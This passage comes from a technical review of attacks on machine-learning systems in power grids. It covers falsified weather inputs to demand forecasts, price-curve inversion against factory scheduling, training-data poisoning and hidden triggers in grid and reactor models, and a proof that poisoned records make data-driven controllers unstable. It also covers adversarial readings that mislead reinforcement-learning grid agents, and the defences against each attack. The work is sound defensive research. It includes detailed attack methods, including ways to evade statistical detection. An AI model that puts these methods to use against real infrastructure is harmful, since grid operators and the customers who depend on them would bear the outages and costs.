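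Warming of 4°F seldom changes real demand by a tenth, so models that made errors this large were probably reacting to temperature much more strongly than customers do. A simpler model might have been less affected by the false temperatures.

### What a 3% error does to a 40-gigawatt system

Suppose a hypothetical system will need 40 gigawatts (GW) at its evening peak, but falsified temperatures lower the forecast by 3%, to 38.8 GW. The operator would then be 1.2 GW short. A reserve of 3% of the forecast would be 1.164 GW, so even if every reserve plant responded, the system would still be short by 36 MW.

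Many operators instead set their fast reserve to cover the secured loss, which might be 1.4 GW on a system of this size. Covering the forecast error would leave 0.2 GW of that reserve. Customers would still have power, but if the largest plant failed during that hour, the system would be 1.2 GW short with no reserve left.

Errors of 3% also happen without an attacker. If a model's average error is 1.6% and its errors follow a normal distribution, it will forecast at least 3% too low in about one hour out of fifteen. Operators plan for errors of this size, but an attacker can choose their day and direction. If an attack lowers the forecast by 3% on an evening when it would already have been 2% too low, the gap between forecast and demand grows to 2 GW.

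Grid operators normally close the gap before customers notice. They update their forecasts during the day, and real demand rises above the forecast once the cold arrives. They can then discharge batteries, buy power from neighbouring grids or start gas turbines, many of which need less than half an hour. Any error that remains at the peak is covered by reserves and load-frequency control, which respond to the real balance of supply and demand and do not use the weather forecast.

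If the attacker falsified only the peak hours of the forecast, the rest of the day would match it, and operators could discover the error too late to correct it. By late afternoon, there is no time to start a steam plant that needs many hours. In a widespread cold spell, the gas turbines may already be running and neighbouring grids may have no power to sell. Battery owners who relied on a similar forecast might have sold their stored energy earlier in the day. Some large customers need hours of notice to reduce their demand, and an operator has no reason to call them when the forecast shows no shortage.

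### Restoring power after a blackout

Operators have thinner margins when they are rebuilding a grid after a blackout. Chao and colleagues simulated restoring a 123-bus distribution network as four separate islands, each powered by batteries and other inverter-connected sources. A neural network forecasts demand from 72 hours of past data, and software uses the forecast to decide which customers to reconnect at each stage.

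One island recovered fully despite the attack. In the worst case, altering four weather values made the second stage of recovery fail and left 81% of an island's demand without power. The false forecast put demand at 2,822 kilowatts, but actual demand was 2,844. Only a few inverters could adjust to the difference, and the simulation limited how much they could increase their output between stages.

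That is a mismatch of less than 1%, so an ordinary forecasting error would probably have made the plan fail too. Demand just after a blackout is especially hard to predict because heaters and refrigerators all restart together. In the same simulation, homes reconnected in the morning initially draw more than twice their normal power. A crew that could adjust the other inverters by 22 kilowatts would also have avoided the failure. The result is therefore better evidence that restoration plans need spare capacity than that attackers could block a real recovery. Chao and colleagues suggest drawing more power from the fixed-output inverters in the early stages, which would leave the adjustable ones more spare capacity later.

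### False price forecasts and flexible factories

Demand forecasts also feed price forecasts, which some factories use to move production into cheap hours, a form of demand response. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, tested whether this lets attackers harm the factories. They trained a neural network to predict the next day's 24 hourly German electricity prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar output and the previous day's prices. Scheduling software then planned production for November 2024, and the researchers calculated the electricity bill at actual prices.

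Two attacks used the iterative gradient method to alter the network's inputs. One made the price forecast as wrong as possible. The other, the mirror attack, was designed to invert the day's price curve so that expensive hours looked cheap.

The mirror attack caused a third to a half as much forecast error but cost the factories more. Suppose power will cost €60 per megawatt-hour at noon and €120 at six in the evening. Lowering both forecasts by €40 leaves noon the cheaper hour, so the factory's plan doesn't change, but swapping the forecasts makes the factory produce in the evening at twice the price. Average forecast error, the usual measure of a model's quality, is a poor guide to the harm an attack can do.

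Kortmann and Cramer measured the size of an attack in standard deviations of the input data, and judged that a person could easily spot changes larger than 0.1. The table gives the simulated effect of the mirror attack on four types of electrolysis plant over the month.

| Plant | Saving from shifting production | Lost at attack size 0.1 | Lost at attack size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 15 MW | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
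| Chlor-alkali, 2.3 MW | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium, 90 MW | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen, 100 MW | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Demand response exposes factories to false data, but attacks small enough to go unnoticed cut the savings by only 4% to 7%. Under the largest attacks, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run steadily. Attacks did more harm in winter than in summer, when cheap solar power gives the price curve a shape that is hard to invert.

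Kortmann and Cramer chose the limit of 0.1 by inspecting the altered curves, not by testing it with operators or detection software. Their simulated attacker also knew the model's parameters, which a real one seldom would. However, the mirror attack is a simple rule of thumb, and they expect that better-designed attacks could cost more.

The study covers the factory's costs, not the effect on the grid. Power is often scarce when it is expensive, so a 100 MW plant running on a false forecast would often add demand when supply is short. One such plant would have little effect on a national grid, but many plants relying on the same false forecast could shift their demand at the same time.

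### Forecasting methods under corrupted data

Most robustness benchmarks falsify the demand history that a model learns from, a form of poisoning, rather than its live inputs. *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (Luo, Hong and Fang, 2018) compared four methods this way. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors and does not square large ones, was the most robust. Ordinary linear regression was a close second, ahead of the neural network. All four failed when the corruption was extensive. *Robustness of short term wind power forecasting* likewise found that none of six wind models stayed accurate under very strong attacks.

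In a later study, *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested methods designed to resist false records. They increased a random share of two years of hourly demand records by 50% on average, then forecast the following year. The table gives the average percentage error.

| Share of records falsified | Ordinary regression | Standard support vector regression | Least absolute error | Weighted support vector regression |
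|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 17.4 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 27.4 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 37.2 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 19.3 |

Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so records far from the rest pull the fitted curve strongly towards them. Minimising absolute errors weakens that pull. The weighted method weakens it further by making a rough fit first and then giving little weight to records far from it. On clean data, both robust methods were almost as accurate as ordinary regression.

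The weighted method did well with 60% of records falsified partly because the false increases varied widely, so the genuine records formed the tightest cluster. At 70%, its error was 9.6%, which rose to 28.3% when the researchers halved the spread of the increases. An attacker who inflated records by similar amounts would therefore do more damage than these averages suggest.

Few attackers would change 40% of the values in an archive by half, since staff would notice. In *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, Jiao, Tang and colleagues observe that extreme outliers are easy to identify, but carefully designed changes can escape detection. Robust regression also does not protect against the temperature attacks of 2019, which falsified live inputs rather than the archive.

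### Checks on weather data and forecasts

Taking weather data from several independent services protects the live input. Suppose two services forecast −3°C and −2.5°C for the evening, and an attacker changes a third to +1°C. The average is −1.5°C, but the median is −2.5°C, so an operator who uses the median is barely affected. The attacker would have to falsify two services to move the median much further.

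The services have to be independent, however, and many weather models start from the same observations. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) describes an attack that altered an AI weather model's starting conditions. In a test that put no limit on the changes, the altered 24-hour temperature forecast looked more like the weather five days ahead than the weather that occurred. If several companies built their products on the same corrupted starting conditions, their forecasts would show the same false temperature, much as TenneT's backup reading matched the frozen one.

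Plausibility limits reject values that cannot be true or that change too abruptly. They are easy to apply, but an attacker can easily stay within them. Kortmann and Cramer removed negative wind output and night-time solar power from their own attack data to keep it within such limits. A change of 4°F would pass most limits on single values. Comparing the service's recent forecasts with readings from the operator's own thermometers is more useful, because a repeated error in one direction would show up over several days. Yue, Hong and Wang (2019) proposed software that detects and repairs long runs of falsified data while the forecasting system is running, in *Descriptive Analytics Based Anomaly Detection for Cybersecure Load Forecasting*.

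An operator can also compare the main forecast with one from a simple baseline model. The vanilla model had an average error of about 3.3% in forecasting New England's total demand, so it could expose an error of 9% to 13% but would often miss one of 3%. The baseline also needs a different source of temperature data, or the same false value could distort both forecasts. A baseline that uses only recent demand avoids that problem, but it reacts late to a sudden cold spell, when an accurate forecast matters most.

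Developers can also train a model on altered examples, as Saber and colleagues did with their relay detectors, but this may make it less accurate. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasting in which such training made the forecasts more robust but less accurate.

When the sources or models disagree and nobody can tell which is right, it is usually safer to schedule for the higher demand. In the 40 GW example, that means paying to keep another 1.2 GW of plants ready. An attacker could exploit this caution by creating frequent false disagreements, but this would raise costs rather than cause a shortage.

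## Poisoned training data

Falsified records in an archive distort every model that staff fit to them, even after the operator has removed the intruder and changed the passwords. Tao's vanilla model is trained on about two years of hourly readings, so a reading altered this week can affect every refit for the next two years.

### From the meter to an approved model

An attacker can corrupt training data at any point between the meter and the final test, and collection may require the least access. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a German doctoral dissertation, tested a program that detects replayed commands in a laboratory substation's network traffic. While the operator recorded traffic to train it, the attacker sent extra copies of a genuine, harmless command that only reads a value. When the copies raised the affected traffic counts by 1%, the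 detector's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.4%, and at 4% it fell to 68.4%. A detector that labeled everything an attack would have scored about 62% on that data. The attacker never accessed the stored training data, but had to know which features the detector used and see how the operator reacted to its alarms.

An intruder with write access to stored data can change the values directly, in the historian or in any copy that analysts work from. If the cleaning software then rejects readings that a poisoned model rates as unlikely, it may throw out genuine ones.

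Attackers can also target the labels in training data. Many models learn from records that a person or a program has marked as "fault" or "normal", or as "theft" or "honest". Changing a label leaves the measurement intact, so plausibility checks on the measurements don't detect the change.

Retraining, which often runs on a schedule, then builds the false records into the model. Validation should catch a bad model, but analysts usually test it on rows held back from the same archive. Suppose demand actually reaches 40 GW on hot afternoons and an attacker has lowered all those records to 38 GW. The model learns to predict 38 GW, the held-back rows also contain 38 GW, and the test shows almost no error. On the next hot afternoon, the forecast is 2 GW too low.

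A corrupted test set can fail to reveal falsification that is consistent. If the attacker had altered only every second hot afternoon, ordinary regression would predict about 39 GW, and the test would show unexplained errors of 1 GW in both directions. The same is true of labels. If someone reverses 10% of them at random, even a perfect model scores only 90% on the corrupted test set. But if every fault on one line is labelled "normal", a model that has learned this false rule can score 100%.

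Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) found part of this effect in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, a public report from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They used a method that picks the labels whose reversal does the most damage. On a small trial dataset, accuracy on the test records fell steeply as they reversed more labels, while accuracy on the training records stayed constant. The results on their reactor data were messier. The same type of model was only 72% accurate before any attack and showed no clear pattern afterwards. A second type, which classifies each record by its nearest neighbours, got worse on every measure, including accuracy on the training records, so a routine check might have caught the attack.

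Staff who compare forecasts with actual demand would see a 2 GW gap on the first hot afternoon. Fault and theft detectors are corrected much less, because nobody may learn about the cases they missed.

### General damage, a chosen error and a hidden trigger

Much of the basic research on poisoning uses standard image collections. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, published in 2026, compared label reversal with hidden triggers, or backdoors, at several poisoning rates on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Sánchez Collado used power data instead, poisoning the training data of a neural network that sorts recorded voltage signals into normal operation and 16 kinds of disturbance. Each signal has 640 values, and the attacker added noise to some of them, chosen at random or with explanation tools, which score how strongly each input influences a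 model's output.

| Values altered | Average accuracy on clean test data | Disturbances passed as normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 26 |
| 160, chosen at random | 69.5% | 1,063 |
| 160, ranked highest by one tool | 38.9% | 141 |
| 43, ranked highly by two tools | 97.1% | 276 |
| 39, ranked highly by another pair of tools | 96.4% | 227 |

The attacks on 160 values cause general damage, which any test on clean data would expose. The attack on 43 values lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points but causes ten times as many disturbances to be classified as normal, though these are still little more than 1% of the disturbed test signals. The result also varied widely between runs (mean 276, standard deviation 372), so an attacker could not rely on it. The attack on 39 values was more consistent. Under targeted poisoning, one of the dissertation's substation intrusion detectors never mistook an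 attack for normal traffic.

Spirito and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in a neural network that distinguishes steady operation of a simulated reactor from transients, which are sudden changes such as a pump failure. They retrained the network on a mix of ordinary records and records that had a fixed pattern in 12 of the inputs and a label chosen by the attacker. Accuracy on ordinary data stayed high, and the pattern made the network give the chosen label. After the team corrected an error in its program, this worked in all 18 trials. Altering five or six inputs was enough, and it made little difference which ones. An attacker could use this method to make the network report steady operation during a transient. The network had only two possible answers and the data came from a simulator, so the experiment demonstrates the method but gives little evidence about the risk at a working plant.

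*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces a trigger's effect on grid operation. (This is a different team from the one that falsified temperatures in 2019.) The attack, GridTroj, poisons models that forecast solar output and other local resources on distribution networks. Earlier triggers made the forecast follow a simple preset shape. GridTroj searches historical data for real days that would have been costly to misjudge, adjusts them slightly, and trains the model to predict the resulting pattern when the trigger appears. The table gives averages over simulated networks of 13 to 123 buses.

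| Task that uses the forecast | Excess over the best possible result, clean model | Same, triggered model | Voltage outside limits, clean model | Same, triggered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, with electric-vehicle charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

In a case study on the 33-bus network, the triggered model overpredicted solar power. Batteries charged too little beforehand, the network bought power at peak prices, and vehicle charging had to stop and start. The settings of the two main voltage-control devices did not change. When the simulation did not allow the operator to cut vehicle charging, the software found no workable schedule.

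Without the trigger, the poisoned model was nearly as accurate as a clean one, with a squared error of 0.050 compared with 0.046 on the 33-bus network. Two anomaly detectors did no better than guessing at finding the poisoned data, but they did much better against an older method that alters half of the training records at random.

The attacker has to poison the training data and later insert the trigger into the live readings. Someone who can do that could also attempt an ordinary evasion attack. GridTroj did about twice as much harm as the evasion attack it was compared with, but that attack targeted a different, less accurate type of forecasting model, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the backdoor.

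### Shared models and stolen electricity

Utilities are often reluctant to pool customers' consumption records. Federated learning lets each utility train a shared model on its own data and send only its model updates to a central server, which averages them. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of the power-grid literature, describes an attack on a demand-forecasting model trained this way, in which compromised participants sent falsified updates.

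A simple average lets one participant strongly influence the shared model. Suppose nine utilities each send an update of +1 for some parameter and a tenth sends −20. The average is −1.1, which moves the model in the wrong direction, while the median is still +1. Researchers call methods that tolerate such participants Byzantine-robust, and *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (2022) cites several. Agah and colleagues describe a proposal to group similar updates so that falsified ones stand apart. Both approaches can also discount updates from an honest utility whose customers are unusual, such as one in a region where most homes have just switched to electric heating.

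Electricity-theft detectors learn patterns of honest consumption and flag meters that report too little. For example, a hypothetical detector might allow a neighbourhood's reported use to fall 5% below what it expects. If thieves distort the training readings to make it allow 10%, they can later under-report by 9% without triggering an alarm. Agah and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoned meter data misled theft detectors and the anomaly detectors in smart metering. They do not give the share of records poisoned or the size of the effect for these studies or the federated one, so their review supports the possibility of such attacks but gives no basis for estimating the damage.

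The same review covers a pricing system that learned by trial and error to maximise a seller's profit. The attacker altered the recorded experience it learned from so that its estimate of how to improve pointed the wrong way. Depending on the attack, the system stopped learning, lost money or raised peak demand.

### A proof that false data can make a controller unstable

Engineers traditionally build a mathematical model of a system and then design a controller for it. As systems become harder to model, some researchers calculate the controller directly from recorded data. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that an attacker who alters those records can make every controller of a common type unstable. The attacker does not need to know the system's equations or the design method.

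The system they consider is

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k)$$

where $x(k)$ is the list of quantities that describe the system at step $k$, such as deviations in frequency or power, and $u(k)$ is the control action. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown. A planner applies a varied series of actions, records what happens and chooses a gain $K$ for the rule $u(k) = Kx(k)$. With that rule, the system follows $A + BK$. Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which one pattern of deviation changes at every step. The system is stable if all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, because every deviation then dies away.

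The attacker leaves the recorded actions alone and adds a multiple $\delta$ of the current state to each recorded next state:

$$\tilde{x}(k+1) = x(k+1) + \delta\,x(k) = (A + \delta I)\,x(k) + B\,u(k)$$

The records now describe a system with $A + \delta I$ in place of $A$. The planner picks a gain that makes $A + \delta I + BK$ stable. If $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the real system $A + BK$, then $\lambda + \delta$ is an eigenvalue of the one the planner sees, so $|\lambda + \delta| < 1$. It follows that

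$$|\lambda| \ge |\delta| - |\lambda + \delta| > |\delta| - 1$$

If $\delta$ is at least 2 in size, every eigenvalue of the real system is larger than 1, and every deviation grows.

For example, the one-variable system $x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k)$ drifts slowly away from zero if left alone. With $\delta = 2$, the poisoned records give a coefficient of 3.1 instead of 1.1. The planner therefore chooses a gain of −3.1, which should remove any deviation in one step. On the real system the result is 1.1 − 3.1 = −2, so a deviation of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8. A more cautious planner would also fail, because the gains that stabilise the false system (between −4.1 and −2.1) do not overlap with those that stabilise the real one (between −2.1 and −0.1).

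When $\delta$ is below 2, the ranges do overlap, and Digge and colleagues prove that the attack no longer defeats every controller. It can still defeat particular ones. With $\delta = 1.2$, a planner who again tries to remove deviations in one step would choose −2.3, and the real system would multiply deviations by −1.2 at each step.

Digge and colleagues simulated the attack on a standard model of a chemical reactor, not a power grid. The model had four measured quantities and two controls, and the planner had 15 samples. With $\delta = -2$, the design software reported success, and the controller stabilized the system represented by the poisoned data. The real system diverged exponentially, with all its eigenvalues outside the stable range. Adding moderate measurement noise did not change this, although heavier noise required a larger $\delta$.

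### Would a rough physical model reveal the shift?

The simplest version of the attack leaves an obvious trace in a time series. In the one-quantity example, a state of 1 and an action of 0.5 lead to a real next state of 1.6, which the attacker records as 3.6. The following row still starts from 1.6, so the two rows contradict each other. Digge and colleagues therefore give a second version that rebuilds the whole series as the false system would have produced it. Statistical checks on how well the records fit together then detect nothing wrong, much as the residual test misses a consistent set of false meter readings.

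Physical knowledge is more useful here, because a planner who knows only that the real system is stable can reject the false records. Most systems that engineers run, including a grid's frequency in ordinary operation, settle by themselves after a small disturbance, so their eigenvalues without the new controller have magnitudes below 1. By the same inequality as in the proof, adding a $\delta$ of size 2 or more pushes all of these magnitudes above 1. The false records therefore describe a system in which every disturbance grows.

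If a frequency deviation of 20 mHz normally shrinks to 19 mHz a second later, the record would show 59 mHz with $\delta = 2$ and −21 mHz with $\delta = -2$, with nothing to cause either change. The error compounds in the rebuilt series, where a coefficient of 3.1 multiplies the starting value by more than 20 million over 15 samples. In the simulation by Digge and colleagues, the false series also moved far from the true one within a few steps, although they describe the rebuilt data as difficult to detect.

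The theorem's other conditions also limit where it applies. Real grids are only approximately linear, and only near one operating point. Generators reach their limits, and relays disconnect equipment, long before a deviation has doubled many times. The theorem assumes that the planner measures every relevant quantity, but operators estimate much of the grid's state. The attacker needs write access to the complete experimental record, and the planner must put the controller into service without first testing it on an independent simulator. But where these conditions hold, no choice of stabilising gain can make up for the false data.

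Smaller shifts are a more serious concern. If poisoning lowers the estimated factor for one slow pattern of deviation by 0.1, a planner could accept an apparent factor of 0.95 when the real one is 1.05, which is unstable. Digge and colleagues suggest that attackers could target such patterns but leave this to future research. A rough physical model can reveal only errors larger than its uncertainty, so it would easily expose a shift of 2 but might miss one of 0.1.

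*Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) examines how statistical tests can help detect poisoned data. In one example, the attacker replaces the recorded control actions with random numbers that have the same average and spread. The false actions look normal, but their estimated effect on the system shrinks to zero as the records accumulate. A standard test of whether the actions help explain the system's behavior reveals the problem. With 1,000 samples, the test score was 233 on clean data and 0.15 on poisoned data.

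Russo then designed an attack that avoids detection by such tests. It makes the fitted model as wrong as possible while keeping the size of the changes, the residuals and their correlations over time close to their original values. On a simulated system with four quantities and 500 samples, changes limited to 5% moved the estimate of $A$ by about 2 on average in matrix norm, and the tests did not detect them. Russo concludes that detection needs both prior knowledge of the system and tests that do not depend on that knowledge. Anyone with a rough physical model should be able to notice an error as large as 2, so here too detection depends largely on knowledge from outside the dataset.

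### Whether researchers have neglected the subject

Agah and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers had neglected poisoning in power grids because they assumed that model training was secure. Their review describes nine evasion studies and eight poisoning studies, a small gap, but fewer of the poisoning studies propose a defence, which is better evidence of neglect. Sánchez Collado's survey of 34 earlier studies gives more support, since only two dealt with attacks meant to make a model useless, both by indiscriminate poisoning. Just six of the 34 published their code, and only one of those programs ran without repairs.

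Since then, the destabilisation theorem, GridTroj and Sánchez Collado's experiments have filled some of the gap. An earlier paper, *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022), planted triggers in models that locate faults by altering a small share of the training data in ways that obey the laws of power systems. Chen and colleagues' claim to have identified the first backdoor threat in power system operation is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The new results are still laboratory experiments, simulations and proofs, and they have advanced attacks further than defences.

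### Defences in training, and their cost on a changing grid

Each defence against poisoning flags data that differ from past patterns, but grids also change for legitimate reasons, such as new data centres, homes switching to electric heating, and batteries changing when customers draw power.

Robust and trimmed losses limit the influence of records that fit badly. If the archive shows demand of 40, 41, 39, 40 and 30 GW on five similar afternoons, the average is 38 GW. Dropping the record with the largest error and fitting again gives 40 GW. This works against scattered false values, but the weighted regression that Luo, Hong and colleagues tested did much worse when the false values resembled one another. Russo notes that reliable recovery seems unlikely against an attacker who can see the data and adapt to it.

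Trimming also discards valid records of new or rare conditions. The first two weeks of records after a 500 MW data centre opens make up about 2% of a two-year archive, and all of them fit a model of the old grid poorly. A method that drops the worst-fitting 5% could remove every one. It could also remove the few days of extreme cold that the operator most needs to forecast well.

Staff can catch sudden changes by running the new model and its predecessor on the same inputs and investigating where they disagree, especially in rare conditions, because an average over all hours hides a targeted error. An attacker can avoid detection by making small changes over many refits. If the operator accepts changes of up to 1% at each monthly refit, the forecast can drift by almost 13% in a year. Comparing each new model with one fixed, much older model exposes that drift, but the older model becomes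 less accurate each year, so staff have to explain more and more harmless differences.

Trusted held-out data is the most direct defence against a corrupted test set. The operator tests each model on records that never passed through the main archive, such as a neighbouring operator's readings of a shared line or consumption from billing meters. These sets are small and expensive to maintain. They also go out of date, so a model that has correctly learned about a new data centre may fail a test on last year's records. The operator has to keep adding recent data and protect it as carefully as the old.

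Limits on automatic retraining give staff time to find a problem before it reaches a working model. An operator can hold new records back for a few months, limit how much retraining can change the model, or require a person to approve the change. These limits also make the model slower to reflect changes in the grid. If demand of 40 GW grows by 5% a year, a model with no trend term, trained on data six months old, will forecast about 1 GW too low. A short delay for routine records and a longer review for unusual ones would reduce that error, but unusual records often carry the new information.

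Retraining a poisoned model helps only if the data is clean. Signed, versioned datasets make a clean copy easier to find. Spirito and colleagues suggest looking for a hidden trigger by checking whether one answer accounts for most of a model's mistakes. An unbalanced dataset can produce the same skew, so finding it is a reason to investigate but does not prove tampering.

Controller designers can also leave a wider stability margin. In the slow pattern example, requiring an apparent factor of 0.8 instead of 0.95 forces the attacker to shift the factor by at least 0.2, which a physical model is more likely to reveal. However, the controller must then respond more strongly to every ordinary deviation, which wears out equipment and amplifies measurement noise.

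Calculations on the archive alone cannot reliably distinguish a real change in the grid from falsified data, because both produce records that break the old pattern. Operators can often check large changes against documents, since a new 500 MW load has a connection agreement, a commissioning date and a bill, which a falsified load usually lacks. These checks take staff time and work poorly for gradual changes, such as heat pumps spreading through a city, where a slow falsification would be easiest to hide.

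## Learned controllers and assistants acting on false inputs

Poisoned training records can make a controller faulty before it goes into service. Even a controller trained on accurate data can act wrongly if an attacker falsifies its live readings. So far, researchers have shown this only in simulations, since grid operators have mostly kept learned controllers out of live operation.

### How a grid controller learns by trial and error

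In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent reads the state of a system, acts, and receives a score called the reward. It gradually adjusts its rule for acting to collect more reward. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical version for a transmission grid. The agent reads demand, each generator's output, the flow on every line and which lines are in service. It can change a plant's output (redispatch), switch a line off, or reconnect a line to a different busbar, one of the conductors inside a substation where lines meet. Reconnecting a line changes the routes power takes, so it can relieve an overload at almost no cost. The reward is a constant minus the cost of energy losses and redispatch, and it falls to zero after a blackout.

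Other agents control voltage by setting how much active and reactive power comes from generators, batteries and inverters (the electronics that connect batteries and solar panels to the grid).

Many agents score each possible action by the total reward they expect to follow it:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

Here $s$ is the observed state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward at each later step, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a step every five minutes, a reward eight hours ahead counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The agent takes the action with the highest score. A neural network estimates the scores, because there are too many states and actions to list. Pan and colleagues put the number of possible layouts of a 118-bus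 grid at about $4 \times 10^{76}$.

Researchers train agents in simulators because trial and error on a real grid would be slow and would cause blackouts. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, report that training took over 100,000 interactions, which would take nearly a year at one every five minutes. The most widely used simulator for line switching is Grid2Op, an open-source program built for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *RL2Grid* (Donti, 2025) is a newer benchmark that uses a simulation framework from the French grid operator RTE and adds safety limits based on operators' advice.

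A trained agent chooses actions very quickly. The review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a learned method that solved the dispatch problem on a 200-bus test grid seven times faster than a conventional solver. But standard training treats line and voltage limits only as penalties in the reward, so nothing in the trained policy prevents an action that violates them.

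### Why a small error can change a switching decision

Suppose an agent has to choose between leaving the grid alone and moving a line to another busbar. It scores the first option at $10 - 8\rho$, where $\rho$ is the flow on a busy line as a fraction of the limit, and the second at 3.2, so the two are equal at $\rho = 0.85$. If the busy line is really at 87% of its limit, leaving the grid alone scores 3.04 and the agent moves the line. An attacker who lowers the reading to 83% raises that score to 3.36, so the agent does nothing while the busy line loads up further.

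A fixed formula such as the area control error responds in proportion to its input, so engineers can calculate how far a false reading like TenneT's will lower the frequency. But the same four-point error would not change what the switching agent does if the line were at 70%.

Protection relays also switch abruptly, but at a limit that an engineer chose and recorded. A neural network's switching points depend on all its inputs together and can only be found by searching. Chen and colleagues found that their agent's best few switching actions had very similar scores, so a slight change in the readings was enough to reorder them. Other outputs hardly changed under attack, such as the active power setting at two generators in one of their voltage controllers.

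The agent may also never have been trained on anything like the false state. Ordinary simulators take each observation from a solved power flow, so the readings always agree with one another. An attacker's readings may be inconsistent, and the agent's training does not prepare it to respond sensibly to them.

### The first attacks, in 2021 and 2022

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, altered the inputs of line-switching agents on simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids. Small changes led to drastically different decisions. The attack altered the readings only when the agent's preferred action was much better than the alternatives, since a wrong choice then does the most harm. Zhang and colleagues report a 32.1% loss of performance and say that the attack could leave part of the network isolated.

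Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the agent's inputs and query it, but knows neither the grid model nor the agent's parameters. The attacker uses the queries to estimate the gradient, as in the temperature attacks of 2019, and changes the readings by at most 5% on a normalised scale. Finding each set of false values took about half a second. The tests covered voltage control on 6-bus and 39-bus grids, with two agents trained by the common methods PPO and A2C. For comparison, the team ran a conventional controller that calculates its actions from a simplified physical model. The table gives the average reward on the 39-bus grid, where values closer to zero are better.

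| Controller | Accurate readings | Random errors | Designed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | −1.4 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| PPO agent | −2.9 | −1.7 | −15.4 |
| A2C agent | −1.4 | −2.2 | −8.2 |

The results varied widely, and the PPO agent even did better with random errors than without them, so the exact ratios mean little. But the gap between the learned controllers and the model-based one is large, and it also appeared on the 6-bus grid.

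In another test on the 6-bus grid, false readings made the PPO agent charge a battery during peak demand. That overloaded a line for more than eight hours of a 24-hour run.

The same team attacked a line-switching agent, which then kept the simulated grid running for an average of 4.9 steps instead of 17.9, or about 25 minutes instead of 90. This agent was weak even before the attack. The competition winners that Pan and colleagues tested on other grids ran for more than 700 steps, so this result is weak evidence of how quickly a good controller would fail.

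Some researchers have proposed learned controllers for emergencies, when software must disconnect customers within seconds to let the voltage recover after a fault. False readings can make such a controller disconnect too few customers, or none. Wan (2022), *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control*, attacked these controllers on a standard test grid and found them vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues report a loss of more than 30% for an attack that keeps the grid from recovering. Wan's proposed defence corrects observations that differ too much from the preceding ones, which could cause problems in an emergency, when genuine readings also jump.

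### Tests on a newer agent

Later agents have weaknesses similar to those of the 2021 agents. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, altered the readings given to a line-switching agent in Grid2Op, but not the simulated 14-bus grid itself. They averaged results over 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks of simulated time. The three sources of error were random faults, a gradient method that changed readings by up to 10% at every step, and a second learned agent that chose when and how to attack.

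| Source of false readings | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Reward and survival time, compared with accurate readings |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, new fault likely at 20% of steps | 6 | Over 90% |
| Random faults, new fault at every step | 34 | Partly below 90% |
| Gradient method | 2 | Over 90% |
| Learned attacker | 53 | Below 30% |

The controller withstood the gradient method, which had been very effective against forecasts and the 2021 agents. Attacking at the right moment apparently mattered more than attacking constantly, which fits the results of Zheng and colleagues. The controller also recovered in some cases, returning the grid to its normal course in about 20 steps after one large deviation and in about 200 after a smaller one.

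Two of the assumptions favour the attacker. The learned attacker could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, and ordinary data-quality checks would probably reject many of those. Tjhay and colleagues also took the 10% limit from Zheng and colleagues, who held that state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. Detection depends on the accuracy of the meters and on whether the changes are consistent with the power-flow equations, because the residual test catches changes that are not. An attacker could avoid the test by changing the data after state estimation, on its way to the agent, but that requires access to the operator's servers.

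### Training against an attacker

Pan and colleagues tested whether training against an attacker makes an agent more robust. Their attacker disconnected power lines in the simulator but did not falsify data. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent handles sudden changes in the grid, which is related to handling false readings but easier, because the agent still receives accurate readings after the attack.

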